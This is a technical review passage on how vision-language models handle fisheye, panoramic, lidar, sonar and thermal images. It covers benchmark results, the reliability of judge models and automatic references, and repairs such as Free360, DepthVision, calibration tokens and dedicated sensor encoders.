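| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.6% | 57.6% | 3.78 | 1.92 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 45.7% | 58.3% | 3.89 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 76.2% | 4.87 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.8% | 81.3% | 4.71 | 4.69 |
| People | 89.8% | 88.9% | 5.19 | 4.79 |

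Adding a second image helped the InternVL models choose answers but roughly halved their report scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these models had too little training in describing differences between images. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports barely changed, so not all vision-language models show this effect. Still, anyone who gives a model both a camera image and a sonar image should test its descriptions as well as its answers.

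### Reference descriptions written by software

Writing reference facts by hand is slow, so large datasets rely on models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dense360*, built 5 million captions of objects in 160,000 panoramas, each with a reliability score. The process had three stages:

1. Software cut each equirectangular image into three overlapping square views and made a fourth by joining the left and right edges, so that the seam would not split objects behind the camera. A segmentation model outlined the objects in these views and in the whole panorama. Outlines that overlapped by more than 70% became one object.
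2. InternVL3 received four pictures of each object: a close-up and versions marked with a box, a contour and a mask. It also received suggested labels and the object's position. It then wrote a brief caption and a detailed one.
3. GPT-4o combined captions into descriptions of whole scenes, for 100,000 of the panoramas. The typical description mentions 12 outlined objects.

To produce the reliability score, InternVL3 received the brief caption and had to find the object again. Another model, SAM, drew an outline around whatever it found. The score is the overlap between this outline and the original one:

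reliability = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

If the original outline covers 1,000 pixels, the new one covers 900 and they share 800, the reliability is 800/1,100, or 0.73.

A high score shows that the brief caption led back to the right object, but the caption can still be wrong. "The man in the blue coat" leads to the right person even when the coat is green, if he is the only man in view. The score also doesn't check the detailed caption, where most of the claims are. Because InternVL3 both writes the captions and searches for the objects, it can make the same error in both steps. If it mistakes a statue for a person, it may well find the statue when asked for the person.

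Correct captions can also get low scores. When Zhou and colleagues tested InternVL3-78B at finding objects from captions, its average overlap was 55.4% for objects in front of the viewer and 46.1% for those behind. Removing low-scoring captions would therefore tend to remove objects near the seam, which are among the most important to include in a panorama test.

The Dense360 benchmark tests captions of 3,000 objects. GPT-4o checks which key phrases from the reference appear in a model's caption, and the score is the share of those phrases it finds. This measures only coverage, so describing a second car that isn't in the image doesn't lower the score.

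| Model | Key phrases covered, front | Key phrases covered, back | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 29.0% | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32.2% | 33.1% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 48.3% | 46.4% |
| Dense360VLM-3B | 52.7% | 50.5% | 51.8% |

GPT-4o's result for the back is weaker evidence of strong panoramic understanding than Zhou and colleagues take it to be, because the back covers a quarter of the circle and only objects that cross the line straight behind the camera are split in the image. Their own model, Dense360VLM-3B, was trained on captions made by the same process as the references, so part of its lead may come from learning which details such captions usually mention.

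Automatic references for sensors that don't record visible light may also include details the sensor can't record. For its captioning part, *SARLANG-1M* (2025), a radar dataset, used models to describe color images and attached those captions to the matching radar images. Unless someone removes these details, a model's coverage score falls when it correctly leaves out a blue roof, and its precision score rises if it guesses one. Before using such references, a tester should have people check a few hundred of their claims against the sensor images.

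### When the judge can't read the image either

Large tests usually rely on a judge model to mark the claims, and its marks can be quite accurate. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), volunteers agreed with the marks on 142 of 150 claims marked as supported and 139 of 150 sentences marked as contradicted. Three of the remaining 11 sentences were correct but conflicted with a faulty reference. The audit covered detailed image captions, so it doesn't show how accurate the marks would be on descriptions of sonar scans.

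The best-known comparison of judges with people has the same limit. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected more than 6,000 human decisions about which of two detailed captions was better, or whether they tied. GPT-4o agreed with people 62.8% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 68.3% of the time. Always choosing the longer caption matched people's decisions 58.5% of the time, so GPT-4o did only about 4 points better than that rule.

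GPT-4o did much better at ranking whole models. When it could consult human-written reference captions, its ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the human ranking. Many individual errors cancel out in an average, provided they don't consistently favor one model. The high correlation therefore supports using a judge to rank models on photographs, but not trusting its judgment of a single claim. Cheng and colleagues used photographs of everyday scenes and acknowledge that other kinds of image may give different results.

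Vision-language models may be worse at judging descriptions of sensor images. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that giving judges the image raised their accuracy by less than 3% on one benchmark and less than 5% on another. The judges tended to favor the more informative answer, even when it contradicted the image. A caption that describes a sonar shadow as a rusty anchor chain is more informative than one that describes it as a dark strip, and a judge that can't interpret the shadow has no basis for rejecting the first caption.

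Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts nearly all true claims on both kinds of image but misses many false ones on sonar:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Real precision | Precision according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95% | 10% | 80% | 78% |
| Sonar images | 90% | 45% | 60% | 72% |

The model's precision really falls by 20 points, but the judge reports a fall of 6. If a is the share of true claims that the judge accepts and b the share of false ones, the tester can correct the score:

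real precision = (judge's precision − b) / (a − b)

For sonar, this gives (0.72 − 0.45)/(0.90 − 0.45) = 0.60, as it should. The correction also magnifies noise, here turning a 5-point error in the judge's figure into an 11-point error. If the judge accepts true and false claims equally often, its marks carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

To measure a and b, people write claims they know to be true about roughly 100 sensor images. They then copy each claim and plant an error in the copy by changing a number, a direction or an object, keeping the wording equally fluent. The judge marks both versions without being told which is which. The tester repeats this with the paired photographs and applies a separate correction to each kind of image. It also helps to report results separately for each type of error, since a judge may catch an invented boat but miss a swapped direction.

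A judge can have a low detection rate because it can't perceive the evidence or because it never uses the image. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that both kinds of judge get the same score. Asking the judge directly about the image can help tell them apart. If it counts the barrels in a sonar image correctly when asked, but accepts a description with the wrong number, it can read the image but isn't using it, so a prompt that requires it to count first may help. If it can't count them, a better prompt is unlikely to be enough.

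In that case, the judge can work from text that people have checked, as Prometheus does in *SenseBench*, or from the paired photograph. A photograph works well for checking objects and directions in a lidar panorama with the same layout. It works less well for sonar, because murky water may hide an object that the sonar detected. A photograph can also lead the judge to accept claims about color, which neither lidar nor sonar images record, so the tester should mark those claims as uncheckable before the judge sees the list.

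## Choosing a repair when a model fails

A model that scores 80% on photographs and 55% on fisheye images of the same scenes may need a different image format, a more detailed prompt or further training. Converting an image takes a few lines of code, while training can require hundreds of thousands of labeled images, so it makes sense to find the cause before choosing a repair.

Two changes to the input narrow it down. The tester converts the images to perspective views, adds sensor context to the prompt, and runs all four combinations. With invented scores for the fisheye example:

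| | No sensor context | With sensor context |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw fisheye image** | 55% | 58% |
| **Perspective views** | 72% | 75% |

Conversion recovers 17 of the 25 lost points and context recovers 3, so geometry caused most of the failure. A thermal image with a camera-like layout needs no conversion. If stating the temperature scale raises the model's score from 55% to 74%, the model mainly lacked knowledge about the pixel values. If neither conversion nor context helps, the model probably needs training, provided that skilled people can answer the questions from the same file. If they can't, the sensor may not have recorded the necessary information, and training can't recover it.

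Both checks can mislead, because separate views may contain more pixels than the original image and a context paragraph may give away the answers. Earlier sections describe controls for these problems, which are matching the pixels per degree and running the model with the context but no image.

The tester should also diagnose failures separately for each type of question, because Tran and colleagues found on 360Bench that conversion can help with some types and hurt with others. On questions about where things are relative to the viewer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 31% in either format, so conversion alone did not help.

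### Breaking the question into steps

Free360, the method that Tran and colleagues propose, uses each format for what it does well and leaves the model unchanged. It works as follows:

1. The model looks at the cubemap and draws a box around each object that the question concerns.
2. Software cuts out each box, and the model describes what is in it.
3. For each pair of objects, software turns the sphere so that the pair sits in the middle of a new equirectangular image. The model then describes how the two are related.
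4. Software checks which cube face contains the center of each box and records, for example, that the shop is in the right view.
5. The model receives all of this as text and answers the question. If it responds that the text is insufficient, it gets the image instead.

Omni-CoT, by Yang and colleagues, builds on the labeled captions of six views that raised scores on ODI-Bench. With these captions, the model gives a first answer. It then picks regions to look at more closely, discards those it judges irrelevant, and revises its answer. Tran and colleagues tested both methods with Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

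| Question type | Cubemap alone | Omni-CoT | Free360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing small things | 58.1% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Counting small things | 27.0% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| Recognizing distorted or split objects | 50.6% | 49.5% | 54.7% |
| Counting distorted or split objects | 42.0% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| Where objects are relative to each other | 28.4% | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| Where objects are relative to the viewer | 30.4% | 41.0% | 53.3% |
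| Giving directions to a place | 30.6% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| Overall | 38.1% | 39.5% | 45.3% |
| Seconds per question | 2.2 | 16.6 | 22.5 |

About two-thirds of Free360's gain comes from the last two question types, which depend on the viewer's position. Step 4 probably explains much of this, because it uses software to convert image position to direction, which models do poorly. Leaving out that step lowered the overall score to 42.8%. Tran and colleagues don't break this loss down by question type, but if it all came from the viewer-relative questions, the score on those would have dropped by about 17 points.

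The directions are precise enough for a four-option question but too coarse for steering a robot. At eye level, an object 40 degrees to the right counts as in front, and one 50 degrees to the right counts as on the right.

Cutting out the objects added 2.6 points and saved time, since the model had fewer pixels to process. Turning the sphere added only 0.6 points and took 1.5 seconds, so it is the first step to drop when time is short. An object missed in step 1 is a harder problem, because later steps work only with objects already found, and the model may answer confidently from an incomplete list.

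Free360 takes 22.5 seconds to produce one answer on an Nvidia H200, a data-center processor. That is too slow for a delivery robot, which would travel 34 meters in that time at 1.5 meters per second, but tolerable for an inspector searching stored panoramas. Using a larger model won't necessarily raise its score, since Free360 scored 45.3% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 45.0% with the 32-billion-parameter version.

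Omni-CoT did better in its own team's tests on ODI-Bench, where it raised o3's score from 62.6% to 70.0%. The captions alone accounted for 6.2 of those 7.4 points, so a user could skip the later steps and keep most of the benefit. The comparison with Free360 may also be slightly unfair to Omni-CoT, because Tran and colleagues had to rebuild it from its description without the original code.

However, the repair lowered scores on questions about the direction of one object from another, from 57.6% to 52.7% for GPT-4o and from 60.0% to 56.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Captions of separate views may leave out how things in different views are arranged. Giving InternVL2.5-8B the close-ups without the relevance check lowered its score from 55.8% to 53.7%, while including the check raised it to 58.0%.

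Adding steps can make answers worse. With DC², a search method designed for large ordinary photographs, the model took over ten minutes per question on the equirectangular images and scored 29.1%, compared with 2.1 seconds and 37.3% without it.

### Turning lidar into something like a photograph

*DepthVision* also changes the vision-language model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Software projects the lidar points into the camera's view and fills gaps with the nearest measured depth. A generator network then produces a color image from the depths, and a smaller network refines it in three passes. The team trained the version for real streets on 28,130 daytime samples from nuScenes, so it produces a daytime scene even from a night scan.

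How much of the painted image the model sees depends on the brightness L of the camera image, on a scale from 0 to 1:

camera share = (L − 0.15) / (0.35 − 0.15)

Below 0.15 the model gets only the painted image, above 0.35 only the camera image, and at 0.25 an equal blend. The team tested two models on night scenes from nuScenes:

| Night questions | Qwen2-VL-7B, camera | Qwen2-VL-7B, with lidar | LLaVA-1.6-7B, camera | LLaVA-1.6-7B, with lidar |
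|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical objects | 53.3% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 73.3% |
| Counting | 88.3% | 84.5% | 78.3% | 83.9% |
| Naming objects | 74.7% | 73.1% | 57.7% | 53.8% |

The first row shows the most encouraging result, but the evidence for it is weak. All the published night scores for safety-critical objects are consistent with a test set of 45 questions. If the set was that size, Qwen2-VL gained six correct answers overall and LLaVA gained seven. A net gain of six would be just significant at the 5% level if the model lost no correct answers, but not if it gained seven and lost one.

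Naming got slightly worse for both models, as one would expect from an image with invented surfaces. *DepthVision* acknowledges that the network has to "hallucinate missing color and texture information". The network may render a parked van white or red depending on its training data. The vision-language model cannot tell an invented color from a measured one, so it can confidently describe the van as red, and it may also report daylight in a scene recorded at midnight.

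In daylight, blending separately at each pixel cut Qwen2-VL's accuracy at naming objects from 94.7% to 63.2%, because it also replaced dark parts of well-lit scenes with painted content. Anyone who uses this repair should switch it off in good light, keep the original lidar rendering for checking, and not use it for questions about color, signs or surface condition.

The tests also lack a control in which the models receive the depth map itself, drawn in gray or false color. Such a rendering shows where things are without inventing their surfaces, and if it had produced the same gain, the generator would be unnecessary. In a simulated night drive, a car using painted images stayed about 10 meters behind the vehicle ahead, while with camera images it left its lane. But that test used an ordinary object detector, so it doesn't show what a vision-language model would have gained.

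### Adding small corrections to a frozen model

Free360, Omni-CoT and DepthVision work with models that users can access only through a service, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude. The other repairs change or extend the model itself, so they require its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Calibration tokens are among the lightest repairs. Duan and colleagues add these learned vectors to a frozen 3D reconstruction model, with eight in most layers. The visual tokens take in information from these vectors as they do from one another, which shifts the visual tokens' values toward those that a photograph of the same scene would produce. Even one vector per layer brought most of the gain.

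Training the added vectors requires no fisheye images or labels. The frozen model first processes a photograph, and its output becomes the target. Software then warps the photograph into a fisheye shape, runs it through the model with the added vectors, and undoes the warp in the output. Training adjusts the vectors to bring this output as close as possible to the target. The original model's accuracy on photographs therefore limits the result, because its mistakes become part of the target.

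This cut VGGT's relative depth error on the KITTI-360 street images from 0.270 to 0.200 with photographs alone, and to 0.111 with labeled fisheye images added to the training. Some of those fisheye images came from KITTI-360 itself, so part of the extra gain may come from training on its cameras and streets. The rest may come from the outer part of the fisheye view, which a warped photograph doesn't contain.

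Gangopadhyay and Wong use a variant called distortion extenders. Each layer stores a set of learned correction vectors e₁, e₂ and so on, and adds a weighted mix of them to every visual token x:

new x = x + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + …

The weights a add up to 1 and depend on how well the token matches each correction, so a patch at the rim can receive a different correction from one in the middle. This lets them compare three ways of adapting the same frozen models. The first two rows give errors on indoor fisheye images, where lower is better, and the last gives overlap on WoodScape, where higher is better:

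| Model and task | Unchanged | LoRA | Calibration tokens | Distortion extenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDepthV2, depth | 0.329 | 0.235 | 0.223 | 0.200 |
| DepthAnything, depth | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.479 | 0.414 |
| LSeg, labeling regions | 0.305 | Not reported | 0.321 | 0.362 |

LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune a model while training relatively few numbers, leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, thin matrices of 1,000 by 16 and 16 by 1,000 hold 32,000 numbers in total instead of a million. LoRA helped UniDepthV2 about as much as the calibration tokens did, but it did not improve DepthAnything. In the depth tests, all three adapted versions also learned to output straight-line distance, so not all of the gain comes from handling the distortion.

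For LSeg, the extenders add only 6.1 megabytes to a 2.9-gigabyte model and about 2 milliseconds per image. Their training for LSeg compares only the outputs of the image encoder. Vision-language models also have an image encoder, so the method should work there too. However, neither team tested a model that answers in text, and a better match between visual tokens does not guarantee better answers.

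### Giving patches their true directions

Several repairs add information about direction to the position encoding, which normally lacks it. In FishRoPE, Ahuja and colleagues replace the row and column in rotary encoding with two angles computed from the lens calibration. One is the angle θ from the line of sight, and the other is the direction around the image center. The encoded offset between two patches then reflects how the lens spreads the scene across the image.

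For an equidistant lens, FishRoPE amounts to using polar coordinates. The full calibration matters only as far as the lens departs from that formula.

They tested the encoding on DINOv2, a general image encoder from Meta, which they kept frozen apart from added LoRA matrices. Replacing ordinary rotary encoding with FishRoPE raised the object detection score on WoodScape from 52.5 to 54.2, and the score for overhead mapping of simulated streets from 61.4 to 65.1. Most of the gain came from the angle θ alone. The direction around the center added only 0.6 and 0.4 points, perhaps because its value jumps from 180 to −180 degrees on the left side of the image. Neighboring patches on either side of that jump get quite different codes, even though the image is continuous there.

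Changing the encoder mattered more than changing the position encoding. Replacing ResNet-18, an older and smaller network, with DINOv2 while keeping FishRoPE raised the two scores by 2.8 and 8.3 points. A team still using an old encoder should probably replace it before working on how it handles image geometry.

Zhou and colleagues applied a related idea to panoramas in Dense360VLM, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with an encoding called ERP-RoPE. The column number rises from the left edge to the middle of the image and then falls again, so that the two edges get neighboring numbers. In a panorama 36 tokens wide, the numbers run 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19 in the middle, then back down to 2. The scores below show how much of each caption's key content the model covered, and how well its outlines of named objects overlapped with the true ones:

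| Model | Captions, all directions | Captions, behind the viewer | Outlines, all directions | Outlines, behind the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.6 | 14.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trained, ordinary encoding | 45.9 | 40.5 | 60.4 | 69.4 |
| Trained, ERP-RoPE | 51.8 | 50.5 | 76.8 | 76.6 |

Training on panoramas raised the caption score by about 31 points, and the ERP-RoPE encoding added another 6. The caption gain from ERP-RoPE was largest behind the viewer, where the seam lies, which fits the explanation that the encoding repairs the seam. ERP-RoPE also raised the outline score by 16 points, but repairing the seam can't explain most of that gain. With ordinary encoding, the model already outlined objects behind the viewer better than those elsewhere, and ERP-RoPE helped least there.

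The formula also gives the same column number to a door a quarter turn to the left and a window a quarter turn to the right. The model can still tell them apart from its image encoder's output, but the new encoding no longer helps. The benchmark tests captions and outlines, so it would hardly reveal a model that had become worse at telling left from right. Zhou and colleagues also multiply the column numbers by a factor meant to correct for the stretching near the poles, but the factor is about 1.57 in every row, so it treats the ceiling and the horizon alike.

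*PanoWorld* avoids the mirrored numbers. It computes each patch's direction on the sphere, and a small network turns that direction into a vector. The visual tokens then take in information from these vectors through cross-attention. A learned gate controls how much of the result reaches the rest of the encoder, which keeps its pretrained design.

This, together with training on panoramas, raised Qwen3.5-9B from 30.8% to 56.5% on PanoSpace-Bench. The grid of labeled angles described earlier, which needs no training, reached 36.4%. The gain was largest for marking the angular extent of an object, where overlap with the true region rose from 1.4% to 73.3%. Accuracy on questions about the seam rose from 41.2% to 65.5%.

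These numbers reflect both the new module and the new training data, so they don't show what the module would achieve alone. The training questions and the benchmark also come from the same panorama-labeling process, which gives PanoWorld an advantage over models that never saw such questions. Its team reports that the gains carry over to two outside tests, one of object search and one of navigation, which is better evidence that the model learned something general.

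If conversion has failed for a fisheye camera with known calibration, changing the encoding is a reasonable next step. For panoramas, the results suggest collecting suitable training data first and changing the architecture only if the model still makes errors at the seam or with directions.

### Teaching the model what the values mean

Geometry repairs don't help a model that mistakes a warm car hood for a sunlit one. If sensor context fixes the answers, the easiest remedy is to include it in every prompt. Training is worthwhile when the context doesn't change the answers or when no one can be relied on to supply it.

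Chung and colleagues' method, diverse negative attributes (DNA) optimization, trains a model with wrong answers as well as right ones. For a thermal image, the right answer might be that a window is bright because heat escapes through it, and a wrong answer might be that the window is reflecting sunlight. Training with both answers for the same image pushes the model away from explanations that fit ordinary photographs. The method leaves the architecture unchanged and needs only a small amount of data from each sensor. Chung and colleagues report consistent improvements on VS-TDX.

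Because the benchmark's wrong options are of the same kind, a model can score higher by learning that "sunlight" is usually wrong when the question mentions a thermal camera, without getting better at reading the image. Reversing the color scale would show whether the trained model can use a scale or has only learned which phrases to avoid.

Yuan and colleagues' VVM-Tuning is meant to teach the more general skill by training models on pictures with invented meanings, like those in VVM-Bench. The average gains were 8.2% in perception and 3.8% in understanding. Understanding improved less, even though the method's explanations of pixel values should help it most. The benchmark may have left little room for improvement there, because models could already guess the answers to many of the questions about meaning.

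VVM-Tuning's advantage is that software can make any number of recolored photographs for training, while real thermal images with measured temperatures are scarce. But a recolored photograph keeps its original outlines, so this training prepares a model better for a new thermal color map than for a new sonar.

### When a new encoder is worth its cost

A sonar image cannot be converted into a perspective view because it lacks height information. Su and colleagues therefore gave SonarLLM a separate sonar encoder that represents position by range and azimuth instead of row and column. Two patches at the same distance from the instrument then share a range value even when they are far apart in a fan-shaped picture.

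On SonarBench's short sonar questions, SonarLLM scored 72.0%, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.5% after LoRA tuning on the same instructions with its ordinary encoder unchanged. Tuning on the instructions alone therefore did not close the gap.

SonarLLM also beat the LoRA model by 14.0 points on camera images, where range and azimuth play no role. Something other than its sonar-specific encoder must have helped there, probably in its training, and may also explain part of its 34.5-point lead on sonar.

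A separate encoder also requires someone to collect sonar data, train the encoder and connect it to the language model. They have to retrain that connection each time they switch to a better language model, and the finished system needs more memory. A separate encoder may still be worthwhile for a company with one type of sonar and thousands of hours of recordings, but it probably isn't for a survey team that uses a different instrument on each vessel.

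By contrast, a November 2026 study of pretrained backbones, the general networks on which developers build specialized models, found that a general backbone transferred well to unseen sensors after fine-tuning and that pretraining on images from the target domain added little. The DINOv2 results on fisheye images are consistent with this, since a strong general encoder helped more than the special encoding did.

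The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. The backbone study compared starting points and found that a general network is nearly as good as a specialized one once both are fine-tuned. SonarLLM's comparison was about how much of the system adapts afterward. LoRA makes limited changes, and the control kept an encoder built for rows and columns. If that encoder discards faint echoes or misreads a shadow as an object, the language model can't recover the lost information from better instructions.

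The type of sensor may also matter, since sonar often lacks the familiar outlines that help a general backbone with thermal and depth images.

Fine-tuning all of Qwen3-VL's ordinary encoder on SonarLLM's sonar images and comparing it with SonarLLM's encoder would test whether the special design is needed. If the fine-tuned encoder came close to 72%, the special design would be unnecessary, but if it stayed near 40%, the case for a dedicated encoder would be strong. A team with the same choice can run a small version of this experiment on its own data before committing to a new encoder.

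### Retesting on photographs and on another device

Any repair that changes a model's weights or visual tokens can damage skills it already had. Duan and colleagues found that calibration tokens trained only on fisheye sequences worsened results on ordinary photographs. Training on both kinds of image prevented this but weakened the fisheye correction. They therefore added a small classifier partway through the encoder that detects whether an image comes from a fisheye lens and blocks the calibration tokens if it doesn't. A retest of this repair should include ordinary wide-angle photographs, which lie near the classifier's boundary and are the most likely to be misclassified.

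Training can also hurt performance on a combination of image types that it was supposed to improve. The LoRA training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 5.4 points on sonar alone but lowered it by 8.9 points on sonar and camera images together. A retest on sonar images alone would have shown a modest improvement and missed the loss.

The photograph test has to be large enough to detect a small loss. Suppose a repair changes 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, so the true change in accuracy is zero. The test would need about 870 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point loss. With 100 questions, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way.

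Testing a repair requires images from other devices as well as new scenes, because the model may have learned the quirks of one lens or scanner. Duan and colleagues trained their tokens with a single family of lens formulas, then tested π³ on rooms rendered with seven lens settings, including formulas outside that family. The reconstruction error fell by 48% to 64% with every setting, which is good evidence of transfer. However, the error after the repair still varied between lenses, at 0.182 with the orthographic formula and 0.107 with the equidistant one.

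Rendered lenses leave out blur, glare and dust, so the final test needs a physical device that wasn't used in training. For lidar, that could be a scanner with a different number of lasers, and for sonar, an instrument with a different beam height. As an extra check on FishRoPE, the tester can supply the calibration of the wrong lens. If the score doesn't fall, the model isn't using the calibration, and its improvement came from something else.

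The repaired model should be compared with the original on the new device. If a repair adds 20 points on the training camera but only 4 on its replacement, most of the gain is specific to the old camera, and the owner should budget for retraining whenever the hardware changes.
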